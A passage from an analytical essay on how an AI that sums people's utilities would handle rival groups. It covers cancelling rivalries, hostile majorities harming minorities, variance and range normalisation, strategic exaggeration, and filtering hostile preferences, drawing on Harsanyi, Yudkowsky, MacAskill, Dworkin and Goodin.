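*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) uses similar algebra for a user who consults several AI systems whose makers have rival commercial interests. If those interests are zero-sum, some weighted mix of the systems' utilities may equal the user's own. In that setting, suitable weights only need to exist. But if an AI serving two peoples counts everyone equally, the sizes of the two populations set the weights, and those weights may not cancel the rivalry.

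### What has to be true

The rivalry disappeared because the peoples were equally numerous, cared equally, and wanted exact opposites on a single question, and because their utilities were on a common scale and linear in z. Any of these conditions can fail.

If only 40 percent of the population is Northern, the average is s − 0.2gz, and the AI leans towards the South. Designers could restore the balance by giving each group half the total weight, whatever its size. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists population weighting and equal weighting among the rules that express different moral priorities. Under equal weighting, if one group is three times as large as the other, each of its members counts a third as much. Equal weighting also requires someone to decide what counts as a group. If the coastal Southerners and the hill Southerners registered separately, the South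 would have two-thirds of the weight.

A smaller group can also balance a larger one if its members care more. If Northerners care to degree a and Southerners to degree b, the rivalry cancels when pa = (1 − p)b. A Northern minority of 40 percent therefore balances a Southern majority of 60 percent if each Northerner cares 1.5 times as much. Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example, in which a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent. In a plain sum, each member of the minority would have to care six times as much to balance the larger group.

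We can't tell from choices alone who cares more. A commenter on the forum post *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* imagines two people who would climb the same number of stairs for vanilla ice cream. One feels strongly about everything, including stairs, and the other is calm about everything. If Northerners resemble the first person and Southerners the second, an AI that looks only at choices will find that their wishes cancel, while one that measures feelings will favour the North.

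Whatever the AI measures, it also needs a common scale. Suppose there are as many Northerners as Southerners, but Southerners care twice as much about the city. A Northerner gives weights of 1 to s and 1 to z, and a Southerner gives weights of 1 and −2. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes combining such weights by treating each stakeholder's list as an arrow, scaling all the arrows to the same length and averaging them. It also mentions making each person's weights add up to one instead.

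If we apply the equal-length method to the two peoples, the AI will give up to about 0.16 of s, the shared goods, to replace shared rule with Southern rule. If we instead scale each person's weights so that their sizes add up to one, it will give up to 0.2. So if Southern rule reduces s by 0.18, the South gets the city under the second method but not under the first. The transplant method itself has no negative weights, so stakeholders can disagree about how much a criterion matters but not about whether it is good or bad, and their weights don't cancel.

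Exact opposition is rare too. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* points out that even terrorists who hate your freedom care a little about things that aren't the opposite of what you care about. More often, two groups give different weights to the same considerations. A commenter on another forum post, *Averaging value systems is worse than choosing one*, uses abortion as an example. One side thinks abortion does terrible harm to the fetus and a ban is little hardship for women, while the other thinks abortion does little harm and a ban is a great hardship. Averaging their values produces an AI that cares about both harms and has to weigh them against each other, not one that is indifferent to abortion.

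The post treats such internal conflict as a flaw, so its author would rather choose one value system than average several. Other commenters were unconvinced. A shopper who wants her bread both large and cheap has conflicting values, but that isn't a flaw. Nor does consistency make values good, since an AI that wants only paperclips has very consistent values and nobody should want to build it.

The straight-line assumption is especially doubtful for a holy city. Suppose each person assigns 1 to rule by their own people and 0 to rule by the other. If everyone values shared rule at 0.5, a Northerner and a Southerner have a combined utility of 1 whether one people rules or both share, so their opposed preferences cancel. If they both value sharing at more than half, say 0.7, it totals 1.4 and the AI chooses it. But if both peoples regard sharing as a disgrace and value it at 0.3, it totals only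 0.6. The AI then prefers outright victory for either side, which totals 1, and is indifferent between the two.

A commenter on the post about Harsanyi's theorem defends this kind of result with an example. One agent values outcomes A, B and C at 0, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 4, 1 and 0. The compromise, B, has the lowest sum. If an AI is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or between B and C, a rule that protects whoever is worse off picks B both times, so each agent gets 1. A rule that adds utilities picks A in the first case and C in the second, so each agent gets 2 on average. This is a good argument if neither side knows which choice the AI will face, but it won't reassure a people that already knows it will lose the city.

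Even when all five conditions hold, opposed preferences cancel only because the AI averages them. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) considers organisations whose managers have opposing views. If every manager must approve a decision, the organisation behaves as if it had the utility of its least satisfied manager, and so favours compromise. If one manager's approval is enough, it favours the extremes. For our two people, the average utility is the same at every z, but the least satisfied person's utility is highest at z = 0 and the most satisfied person's is highest at either end.

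### The jump near an even split

Now suppose 501,000 of a million people are Northerners. The average becomes s + 0.002gz. If changing z doesn't reduce shared goods, the AI sets z to 1, which gives the North complete control.

The size of the majority makes no difference to this result, because 0.002gz increases all the way to the limit. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes more generally that someone with linear preferences who prefers a step in one direction also prefers every larger step in that direction. Compared with shared rule, each Northerner gains g, each Southerner loses g, and the average rises by 0.002g. Both peoples have a strong reason to recruit, because a majority of one person would produce the same result.

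A more elaborate way of adding utilities can also have jumps. The forum post *Combining individual preference utility functions* proposes dividing each person's utility by the utility they could expect if a randomly chosen person decided everything. When that expectation is exactly zero, the rule switches to a different divisor. According to the post, the combination "has multiple discontinuities".

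A small majority may not be enough to put one group in power if its rule would damage something both groups value. Suppose Northern rule would lower s by 0.1 compared with shared rule, perhaps because some Southern doctors would leave, and suppose g = 1. Northern rule then raises the average only if 2p − 1 is greater than 0.1, so Northerners must make up more than 55 percent of the people. If Southern rule would lower s by the same amount, the AI keeps shared rule whenever the Northern share is between 45 and 55 percent.

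In general, a majority needs a share of more than 0.5 + c/(2g), where c is the loss in shared goods if it wins and g is how much people care. The table keeps c at 0.1 and varies g.

| How much people care about who governs (g) | Share a majority must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 52.5% |
| 5 | 51% |

The protection is therefore weakest where people care most about the rivalry, and it also weakens as the AI gets better at governing. A very capable AI might persuade the doctors to stay, keep order without violence and put the North in charge with almost no harm to anyone's health or safety. That would make c small, and the band around an even split where the AI has reason to leave the balance alone would nearly vanish.

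The jump disappears if each further step towards victory costs more than the last. Suppose the cost is 0.1z², so that complete victory still costs 0.1. With g = 1, the best value of z is 5(2p − 1). That value is only 0.01 when the North has 50.1 percent of the population, 0.5 at 55 percent, and 1, which is complete Northern control, at 60 percent. Control then changes fairly smoothly with population share, although a people with 40 percent of the population ends up with no say.

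### Peace or neglect?

At an even split, the AI has no preference between shared rule and complete victory for either side.

With one Northerner, one Southerner, s = 1 and g = 1, the two people's utilities are (2, 0) under Northern rule, (1, 1) under shared rule and (0, 2) under Southern rule. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* argues that (2, 0) must be as good as (1, 1). An impartial group doesn't care who gets the 2, so (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally good, and a fair coin toss between them is as good as either. Each person's expected utility from the toss is 1, which is what shared rule gives them for certain, so the toss is also as good as shared rule. Victory for either side is therefore as good as shared rule.

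Since the AI is indifferent to z, anything that affects s will decide who governs. If Southern rule would free up one more hospital bed, the South gets the city. If shared rule requires two sets of officials and rule by either people requires one, the AI will give the city to one people to save on salaries. Telling it to break ties in favour of sharing would hardly help, because the difference in hospital beds or salaries means there is no tie.

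The best argument for calling this peace is that rivalry is expensive. If the two peoples raise equally strong armies, the border stays where it would have been without them, but there is less money for hospitals. Suppose the armies lower s by 0.2. An AI that disbands both armies and leaves the border alone makes everyone better off by 0.2. Neither people could sensibly want the AI to fight hard on both sides instead. Any effort to move z would frustrate half the population exactly as much as it pleased the other half.

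The utopia-maximizer post offers a similar reason for optimism. Two people rank three good worlds in opposite orders, but both much prefer any of these worlds to three terrible ones. It argues that both would be happy enough with any of the good worlds, even one picked at random. A commenter objected that he would not be happy enough in a flatworm's ideal world, even if he preferred it to a terrible one. How much a Northerner should worry about Southern rule likewise depends on how much she cares about the city compared with safety and health. Southern rule in a safe city is a small disappointment to a Northerner who cares about little besides safety and health, but it is a catastrophe to one who thinks her people's life has no point without the city, even if she is safe and healthy.

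The argument that this is neglect is that the average leaves out how much the question matters to people. A city where half the people would die for Northern rule and the other half would die to prevent it has the same average, s, as a city where nobody cares who governs, so an AI that maximises the average will treat the two cities alike. A human mediator who knew how much the question mattered would refuse to settle it for the sake of one bed.

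Cancellation is much easier to defend when people disagree because they make mistakes. If Northerners and Southerners are all guessing how high a river will rise, their errors may balance, and the average may be better than most of the guesses. Halpern (2026) notes in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers who learn from human judgements typically treat conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one truth. But the question of who should govern the city may have no true answer, in which case the two peoples' wishes are not noisy observations of one.

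The neglect argument seems the stronger one against a plain average, since the AI still decides the dispute, but for reasons that neither side considers important. One way to prevent this is to let the AI withhold judgement. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends Harsanyi's theorem to people and planners who each have several utility functions and prefer one option to another only when all of their functions agree. The planner has to add up every combination of the people's utility functions.

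Suppose each person in both groups knows only that g, how much the city matters to them, is between 0.5 and 1.5. With equal numbers and equal weights, and leaving aside the effect on shared goods, replacing shared rule with Northern rule could change the average by anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The AI will therefore prefer Northern rule only if it improves s by more than 0.5, so one hospital bed is no longer enough. But this caution depends on people being unsure of their own values. If everyone knew that g was exactly 1 and the weights stayed fixed, the AI would be indifferent again.

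Yudkowsky's essay proposes a different safeguard. His AI would act only on strong agreement that met no strong disagreement, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It would not give the city to the South for one bed, or to the North for a majority of 50.1 percent. He soon demoted these rules to optional features of a future society, because he feared they would make it too hard to replace the AI's original design with a better one. Both safeguards favour whoever already governs the city, since an AI that declines to decide will usually leave things as they are.

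### Cancellation over time

Opposed values might also cancel over a long history, without any AI to average them. The utopia-maximizer post imagines pizza-lovers ruling for 100 years and seafood-lovers ruling for the next 100. Each group promotes its favourite food, but both make it easier to get tasty food. Their particular tastes might cancel while progress on their common aim accumulates. The post suggests that this could help explain why the world mostly gets better.

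Suppose 100 rulers follow one another, each equally likely to favour either side, and each improves health by the same amount. The two sides' totals will typically differ by about ten reigns, while health improves by 100 reigns' worth. After 10,000 rulers, the typical difference is about 100 reigns, which is only 1 percent of the total. The imbalance keeps growing, but it shrinks relative to the shared gain in health.

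The author doesn't "strongly believe in this" and allows that the process may be too noisy for the view to be useful. Power is unevenly distributed, and rulers can push history a long way in their preferred direction. The arithmetic also assumes that one victory doesn't make the same side more likely to win again, but rulers usually try to make sure it does. Some of what they do is irreversible. If the North demolishes a Southern temple, a century of Southern rule won't bring back the original, and demolishing a Northern temple in return would leave the city without either temple.

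Even if the totals balance, a Southerner who spends her whole life under Northern rule gets nothing from the century of Southern rule that follows. The alternation also depends on rulers being able to lose power, so an AI that gave the city permanently to one side would end it.

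## When a sum turns hostility into harm

When an AI sums the values of two peoples who hate each other, their hatred doesn't cancel out the way rivalry over a city does, and it can lead the AI to harm one or both of them.

### Seventy against thirty

Suppose a town has 70 Northerners and 30 Southerners. Let N be the Northerners' average welfare and S the Southerners', each on a scale from 0 to 10. Everyone gives their own group's welfare a weight of 1 and the other group's a weight of −h, so h measures how hostile people are. A Northerner's utility is N − hS and a Southerner's is S − hN. Adding up all 100 people gives:

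70(N − hS) + 30(S − hN) = (70 − 30h)N + (30 − 70h)S

If h is 0.5, people would let their own group lose one point if the other group lost more than two. The Southerners contribute 30 to the weight on their own welfare, and the Northerners subtract 35. The total is −5, so the AI gains by harming the Southerners.

For example, closing the Southern hospital might take S from 8 to 0 and leave N at 8. Each Southerner would lose 8 points of utility, for a total of 240, while each Northerner would gain 4, for a total of 280. The sum is now 55N − 5S, so the AI would close the hospital even if this left the Northerners slightly worse off, as long as N fell by less than about 0.7.

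The weight on S turns negative when 70h is greater than 30, so when h is above 3/7 (about 0.43). In general, the threshold is the size of the minority divided by the size of the majority.

| Minority's share of the population | Hostility (h) above which the AI harms the minority |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 40% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.01 |

A minority of 1 percent is in danger from a majority that hardly thinks about it. This is partly because, in the model, each Northerner gets the same satisfaction from a fall in the Southerners' average welfare however few Southerners there are. If Northerners got less satisfaction from hurting a smaller group, small minorities would be safer than the table suggests. But people can hate a tiny minority as intensely as a large one, so the assumption isn't far-fetched.

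### When everybody prefers ruin

Now suppose there are 50 people in each group and h is 1.2. The sum becomes −10(N + S), so the AI harms both groups. With two good hospitals, N and S are both 8, and everyone has a utility of 8 − 9.6 = −1.6. With no hospitals, N, S and everyone's utility are all 0. Each Northerner would most like to keep her own hospital and close the other one, but all 100 people would choose no hospitals over two.

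Replacing addition with another rule wouldn't help here, because most alternatives also require the AI to follow unanimous preferences, as Harsanyi's third premise does. To keep the hospitals open, the AI would have to overrule everyone or leave their hostile preferences out of the count.

An h above 1 is extreme, since it means people would give up more than one point of their own group's welfare to reduce the other group's by one. In Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv's game, players mostly chose not to hurt the other group, even when hurting it cost no more than helping their own.

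Rivalry over rank is much less dangerous between groups of equal size. Suppose everyone cares about their own group's welfare and also gives a weight of r to its lead over the other group, so that a Northerner's utility is N + r(N − S) and a Southerner's is S + r(S − N). With 50 people in each group, the leads cancel and the sum is 50(N + S), whatever r is. Maximizing that sum gives both groups good hospitals, even if each is obsessed with beating the other.

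We can split the hostile Northerner's utility in the same way: N − 1.2S = (N − S) − 0.2S. When we add the two utilities, the Northerner's wish to be ahead, N − S, cancels the Southerner's S − N. The Northerner's −0.2S and the Southerner's −0.2N remain.

When h is below 1, a hostile person and a competitive one can have the same utility function. For example, N − 0.5S could describe a Northerner who dislikes Southerners, or one who bears them no ill will but cares equally about her group's welfare and its lead over them, since 0.5N + 0.5(N − S) = N − 0.5S. Either motive leads the AI to harm Southerners if there are 70 Northerners and 30 Southerners, but to harm no one if the groups are equal in size. A large majority that only wants to be well ahead can therefore be as dangerous to a minority as one that hates it.

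### A mild wish and a solid majority

In one of Thomas Cederborg's thought experiments from 2025, 51 percent of people mildly want the other 49 percent hurt. The 51 percent are a solid majority, meaning more than half of the people, who agree with each other on every question. A voting rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion must choose an option that would beat every other in a two-way majority vote, if there is one. The majority's favorite option wins every such vote, so the rule must choose it even if it includes hurting the minority.

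The criterion takes no account of how strongly anyone feels, though it sounds like ordinary democratic fairness. Suppose 51 people would each gain 0.01 from the harm and 49 would each lose 1. The total gain is 0.51 and the total loss is 49, so an AI that adds utilities would leave the minority alone.

Whether adding is safer depends on how designers scale the utilities. If the only options are to hurt the minority or leave them alone, and each person's worse option is scored 0 and better option 1, harm wins by 51 to 49. Extra toys outweighed a child's life in the same way in the case Peitler and Schlag discuss. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) prove a more general result in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. When there are only two options, any method that scales people by the spread of their utilities over those options turns the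 sum into a majority vote.

They also show that a planner who rescales each person's utilities for every new choice can make circular choices. Suppose 40 people prefer C to B to A, 30 prefer A to C to B, and 30 prefer B to A to C. Given two options at a time, the planner picks B over A, C over B, and then A over C. Partly for this reason, MacAskill and colleagues prefer to scale each person's utilities once, over all the options that might ever come up.

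### How Bob outvotes billions

MacAskill and colleagues favour variance normalisation, which gives everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. It does this by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

They write mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they intend the method for combining people's preferences too. They aim to give everyone an equal say. A person who is indifferent between all the options has no say, so we can measure anyone else's say by how far their utilities are from complete indifference. If we treat each option as a dimension in space and measure distance in the ordinary way, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Their second argument is based on how much a person could expect to gain, by their own standards, from a slight increase in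 their weight. Under certain assumptions, only variance normalisation makes this gain the same for everybody.

Cederborg's other thought experiment is about a man called Bob, who values one outcome and is indifferent between the rest. When an AI scales everyone's utilities to equal variance, Bob's preference can outweigh those of billions of people.

The definition allows this. Suppose Bob gives one of n equally weighted outcomes a utility of 1 and the others 0. His standard deviation is then √(n − 1)/n, or about 1/√n for large n. Dividing his utilities by this stretches the gap between his favourite and the rest to about √n. In the table, each ordinary person's utilities are spread evenly from worst to best. The ordinary people all agree on which outcome is best, and they all rank Bob's favourite worst.

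| Number of outcomes | Gap between Bob's outcome and the rest | Gap between an ordinary person's best and worst | Ordinary people Bob can outvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.5 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 288 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 34 billion | 3.5 | 9.9 billion |

The case in the last row is less unusual than it looks. If we describe the future with 70 yes-or-no questions, there are 2⁷⁰ possible outcomes, one for each combination of answers. One of them could be a world in which everyone except Bob suffers terribly.

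With only four outcomes, though, Bob has less influence than anyone else. His power comes from dividing the future very finely and giving his outcome the same tiny weight as each of the others. If the outcome he wants had a tenth of the total weight, the gap would be only 3.3. MacAskill and colleagues use equal weights as the simplest case in their argument about distance. Otherwise, they base the weights on how likely the decision-maker thought each option was to arise before seeing any evidence. Designers who combine different people's preferences would have to choose one set of weights for everybody, and that choice would determine whether Bob is harmless or controls the result.

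Giving Bob a large say has some logic. If options turn up at random, the one outcome he cares about is hardly ever available, and he has no stake in any other decision. His large say on rare occasions makes up for having none the rest of the time. But a very powerful AI might make one enormous decision with almost every outcome available, including Bob's, and he would then be certain to get his large say.

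The proof about equal gains doesn't justify giving him the world in that case. It covers only a tiny increase in one person's weight and assumes that, before we know what people want, every option is equally likely to be popular. That assumption fails when billions of people all dread the same outcome. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromises between agents with different goals, also describes the assumptions behind the equal-say result as relatively strong. It adds that variance normalisation can leave one party expecting to lose from a compromise, and treats this as a serious fault.

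### Range normalisation and exaggeration

Under range normalisation, the scale from 0 to 1 that Hibbard uses, Bob can add at most 1 to his favourite outcome's total, so two people who strongly oppose it can outvote him. Economists call the resulting sum relative utilitarianism, and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) lists three separate derivations of it from axioms.

MacAskill and colleagues object that this method gives too much influence to anyone who divides the options into two classes. Their example is Sophie, who has 99 percent confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1 percent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, so a few deaths make up a tiny part of it. On the other theory's scale, a single lie takes her from the top to the bottom.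 The method would therefore require Sophie to tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolute rule were only 0.000001 percent.

The same thing can happen between people. A Northerner who cares only about whether her people rule the city uses her whole scale on that question, while a Southerner who cares about the city and many other things has to divide his scale among them.

This gives people a reason to pretend to be simpler and more extreme than they are. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that normalising prevents the crudest exaggeration, which is multiplying all of one's ratings by a million to outweigh everyone else. But people can still move their middle ratings up or down.

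Suppose 55 Northerners and 45 Southerners have to choose a site for one hospital. They could build it on the north bank of a river, on the south bank or on an island in the middle. Everyone rates their own bank at 1, the other bank at 0 and the island at 0.8.

| Site | Total if everyone is honest | Total if Northerners rate the island at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| North bank | 55 | **55** |
| Island | **80** | 36 |
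| South bank | 45 | 45 |

With honest ratings, the hospital goes on the island, which almost everyone likes. If the Northerners claim that the island is worthless to them, they get the north bank. Each Northerner gains 0.2 and each Southerner loses 0.8. The Southerners can reply by rating the island at 1, but this only raises its total to 45. By lying about the compromise, the Northerners get the same result as they would from a majority vote.

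Variance normalisation makes this lie a little less effective. A Northerner who rates the sites 1, 0 and 0 has more spread-out utilities than one who rates them 1, 0.8 and 0, so the method shrinks her numbers more. This lowers the north bank's total by about 8 percent, but the north bank still wins. A forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, reports that people can gain by lying under any normalisation that avoids outcomes everyone would want to change and doesn't make one person a dictator.

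An AI that could read people's real preferences would remove the benefit of lying, but not the benefit of having extreme preferences. If the Northerners raised their children to despise compromise, the children's honest ratings would have the same effect as their parents' lies.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* proposes measuring each person's utility relative to the value they place on one more unit of some common good, so the scale depends on neither range nor variance. If the good were a day of healthy life, a Northerner's hatred would count for as many days as she would give up to see Southerners suffer. That seems a sensible way to separate serious hatred from idle talk. But the scale can't measure the utility of Bob, who wants no extra days of health, and it gives great weight to a fanatic who would give up almost all of his healthy days. The paper does not claim that these numbers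 measure how people really feel.

### Yudkowsky's 80 percent

Yudkowsky acknowledges in his essay on CEV that extrapolating people's wishes might not prevent a majority from doing harm. He imagines that only 20 percent of humanity is kind, or would become kind after extrapolation, and that the rest are selfish. The selfish majority wouldn't vote to send themselves to hell, but they might let anyone with computing power use it however they like, even to create innocent minds and torture them. The 80 percent would lose nothing under that rule, so it would pass. They might also take away the minority's vote or make sure the minority grew up selfish too.

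This can happen even if nobody in the majority hates anyone. The minds that would be tortured don't exist yet when people vote, so they affect the result only through the people who care about them. If an AI added up utilities instead of holding a vote, it would prevent the torture only if each kind person cared more than four times as much about preventing it as each selfish person cared about being free to do it.

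Taking away the minority's vote is worse, because it also removes whatever protection the sum gives them. In the town of 70 Northerners and 30 Southerners, with an h of 0.1, the Southerners' welfare has a weight of 30 − 7 = 23, so the AI looks after them. If the Northerners could first exclude the Southerners from the count, the weight would be −7, and the AI would try to reduce the Southerners' welfare. An AI that only maximised the original sum would have no reason to exclude anybody, but Yudkowsky wanted a sufficiently strong majority to be able to rewrite the AI's procedure completely.

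Yudkowsky calls the 80 percent scenario "a real possibility" but declines to add a rule against it. He argues that extra rules would make the design more complicated and more likely to contain an error, and that they might forbid something sensible. Programmers who adjusted the procedure until it gave the answer they wanted might as well not consult humanity at all. When a reader, Christian Rovner, objected that some rights should not depend on what a majority thinks, Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about such rights only from people who believe in them. He thought programmers who wrote in their own bill of rights would be taking over the world. He expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten.

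But he would let the programmers refuse. They could switch the AI off before its final launch, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, they could try a different starting point, such as extrapolating an imaginary population of much kinder people, but he thought they should stop after about three attempts.

This is a good argument against a long list of rights, but I find it weaker against a single rule that nobody can be excluded from the count. Yudkowsky admits that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision by the programmers. Letting 80 percent of people exclude the rest is part of that decision, so the programmers would be responsible for it. The Last Judge also leaves the minority dependent on one person's conscience.

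### What might protect a minority

Real majorities are rarely united, and a little disagreement can be enough to split one. Suppose the 51 Northerners who mildly want to hurt the 49 Southerners also disagree about where to build a hospital. Twenty-six want it on the east bank and twenty-five on the west, and all 51 care more about the site than about hurting anyone. The Southerners don't mind where it goes as long as nobody hurts them.

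"East bank with harm" now loses to "west bank without harm" by 26 votes to 74, because the 25 western Northerners vote with the Southerners. "West bank with harm" loses to "east bank without harm" by 25 to 75. Each harmless option also loses to another option, so no option beats all the others and the Condorcet criterion does not apply. A rule that then chose an option with the narrowest worst defeat would spare the Southerners.

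This works only because the Northerners' hostility is mild. If they all cared more about hurting Southerners than about where the hospital goes, they would all vote to hurt Southerners and win by 51 to 49, whatever the site. Similarly, a majority that is divided in peacetime may vote together during a war on the issue that matters most to it.

Another hope is that most people's hostility is weak or based on a mistake. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his former wish, so Yudkowsky would not count killing Steve as part of what Fred really wants. Yudkowsky thinks most people long to be better than they are, but he calls his grounds for this "worthless reasoning" because they are only intuition. Some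 hostility would also survive better information, since a Northerner whose family died in a massacre may already have all her facts right.

The weight on the Southerners' welfare can be negative even when most Northerners are free of hatred, because the sum depends on their average hostility. If 63 of the 70 Northerners bear the Southerners no ill will and the other 7 have an h of 5, the weight is again 30 − 35 = −5. Range normalisation helps a great deal. If N and S can each vary independently from 0 to 10, a fanatic's utilities span 60 points and a peaceful person's span 10. Once everyone has the same range, the seven fanatics together subtract only about 6 from the 30 that peaceful Southerners contribute.

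Adding also gives strong interests more weight than weak ones, so it protects the 49 percent when the majority's wish is mild and the scale reflects what each person stands to lose. That protection weakens as the number of onlookers grows. Suppose eight billion people would each get a pleasure worth a millionth of their full range from watching one woman suffer. Their pleasures add up to 8,000, but under range normalisation her suffering can subtract at most 1, however terrible it is, because the limit on Bob and the fanatics also applies to her. If the AI gave no weight to pleasure in her pain, she would be safe however many people watched.

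## Removing hostile preferences before adding

Philosophers and economists have often wanted to remove hostile preferences before adding up the rest. They disagree about which to remove because they disagree about what is wrong with hostile preferences.

### What to remove, and why

Harsanyi wanted to exclude some hostile preferences, although his theorem is the usual reason for adding preferences together. He thought that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for her, meaning the preferences she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was in a fit state of mind to choose. But he would have ignored preferences that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they passed that test. He argued that our duties to each other rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards a Northerner can't oblige anyone to help her hurt a Southerner. Her preferences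 about safety and hospitals would still count.

Harsanyi did not explain how to recognise malice. The philosopher Leonard Nelson had earlier distinguished legitimate interests from illegitimate ones. Harsanyi regretted that Nelson gave no clear criterion for telling them apart, but he put off looking for one himself. A designer who followed Harsanyi would have a list of four emotions but no test for whether a particular wish comes from one of them.

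In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin sorted preferences by what they are about rather than by the emotion behind them. A personal preference concerns what the person who holds it gets, and an external preference concerns what other people get. Dworkin objected to counting external preferences, even kind ones, because some people then count more than once. Suppose two patients need the same surgeon, and one has forty devoted relatives while the other has nobody. If an AI adds up everyone's wishes, the second patient loses because no one else's wishes are added to his.

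The economist Yew-Kwang Ng also argues for ignoring people's concern for others, whether kind or malicious, where that concern departs from their own welfare. But pleasure is part of welfare, so if a Northerner enjoys watching Southerners suffer, her enjoyment would apparently still count.

Personal and external preferences are often hard to separate. A Northerner who wants a hospital ward without Southerners has a preference about her own stay, but only because she despises them. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) treats personal preferences based on external ones as a separate problem. Dworkin relied on individual rights to forbid the kinds of decision that external preferences would probably have produced. He did not expect voters or legislatures to separate the two kinds of preference.

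Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, objects that rights block certain outcomes but leave nasty preferences in the calculation, where they can still affect the choice among the remaining outcomes. Suppose designers forbid an AI to close the Southern hospital. If the AI still counts hatred of Southerners, it may cancel the bus that takes them there, and if the designers forbid that too, it may move the pharmacy. Forbidding every option that hatred might favour would also rule out many things that people want for decent reasons. So Goodin would rather not count the hatred at all. He adds that a government disrespects people by counting a wish to humiliate them, whatever it then decides.

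Goodin calls this laundering preferences. He looks for reasons to do it among people's own preferences, so that nobody has to impose an outside standard. A person may wish she did not have a certain desire, or the desire may conflict with what her other desires imply. People may also agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if everyone else does the same.

That agreement is least likely where a minority most needs it. In the town of 70 Northerners and 30 Southerners, with hostility at 0.5, each Northerner has a utility of 8 if the AI closes the Southern hospital and 4 if both hospitals stay open, so she has no reason to agree. Even someone equally likely to turn out to be any of the 100 people would expect a utility of 4.4 from the closure and only 4 from the agreement.

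Goodin also argues that sadists have an implicit reason to want their preferences ignored. He borrows Hegel's idea that a master gets no satisfaction from being honoured by people he treats as things. A sadist, he says, likewise enjoys humiliating people only because they have dignity, so he needs society to recognise it. This may be true of some bullies. But a Northerner who wants hospital beds to stay empty while Southerners are sick only needs the Southerners to be sick, whether or not anyone recognises their dignity.

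In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong worries that an AI that simply adds people's preferences might give a majority too much power, and he considers two filters. One removes every preference about other people, much as Dworkin's distinction would. The other removes only anti-altruistic preferences, meaning preferences that others suffer, which makes it closer to Harsanyi's. Armstrong suspects that most people would accept the narrower filter as a compromise, because they usually care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's.

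### Rights, religion, punishment and rank

The two filters give very different results for some common preferences.

| Preference | Remove all preferences about others | Remove only hostile ones |
|---|---|---|
| Others should have human rights | Removed | Kept |
| Others should join my religion | Removed | Kept if meant for their good |
| Wrongdoers should suffer | Removed | Kept if it deters crime or satisfies a victim |
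| My group should rank higher | Removed | Unclear |

Armstrong points out that wanting others to be free from oppression is as much a preference about other people as wanting them to adopt one's religion. The broad filter would therefore remove both. Oppressed people's wishes for their own freedom would still count, but so would the wish of a landowner who profits from forced labour, because wanting the money is a personal preference. The objections of everyone who is appalled by how he gets it would be removed.

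The broad filter would be worse for anyone who can't yet express a wish. In Yudkowsky's story about a selfish 80 percent, only the concern of the kind 20 percent protects the minds that people might create and torture, and the filter would delete that concern. Yudkowsky also considers an AI that simply grants each individual's own wishes. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an ordinary adult. Her parents want that for her, and if their wish doesn't count, the AI might help her grow into something they would find horrifying. He once believed that nobody should affect anyone else without their consent, but he became less sure, partly because such a rule would eliminate so much of human nature.

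The narrow filter keeps the preferences of parents and human rights campaigners, but it also keeps those of missionaries. If nine-tenths of a town sincerely want the other tenth to convert for the good of their souls, the wish is kind, so the filter doesn't protect the minority from it. To discount the wish because the religion is false, an AI would have to decide which religions are false, and every group would want to control that decision.

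Armstrong would keep a wish for punishment if the punishment deters crime or gives a victim retribution, but not if someone wants it only for the sake of abstract justice. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* similarly distinguishes punishing people who break social norms from making people worse off out of spite, envy or malice. Economists study spite in games where players can destroy each other's money, but spite and punishment are harder to tell apart outside a laboratory. In a blood feud, a filter that allows retribution for victims would keep both families' wishes for revenge.

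Preferences about rank are even harder to filter. Armstrong wonders how wanting higher status clearly differs from wanting others to have lower status. A Northerner with the utility function N − 0.5S may dislike Southerners or may just want to be ahead of them. A filter that uses only her utility function has to treat both motives alike.

An AI could delete every negative weight on other people's welfare, which would leave her with N and keep the Southern hospital open. But it would also ignore many harmless rivalries. Two chess players each want the other to lose, and neither would be pleased if an AI ignored both wishes and arranged a draw.

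To distinguish a chess player from a bully, the AI has to know why people want what they want. Goodin makes the general complaint that economists, in describing preferences, record how people rank outcomes but leave out their reasons. He is right that the reasons matter, but a Northerner can't tell the AI how much of her wish to win is spite if she doesn't know, and she has a motive to call the spite something nicer.

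### Sen's liberal paradox

Ignoring preferences about other people can also lead to an outcome that everybody likes less. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that letting people make their own private choices can conflict with unanimity, the principle behind Harsanyi's third premise.

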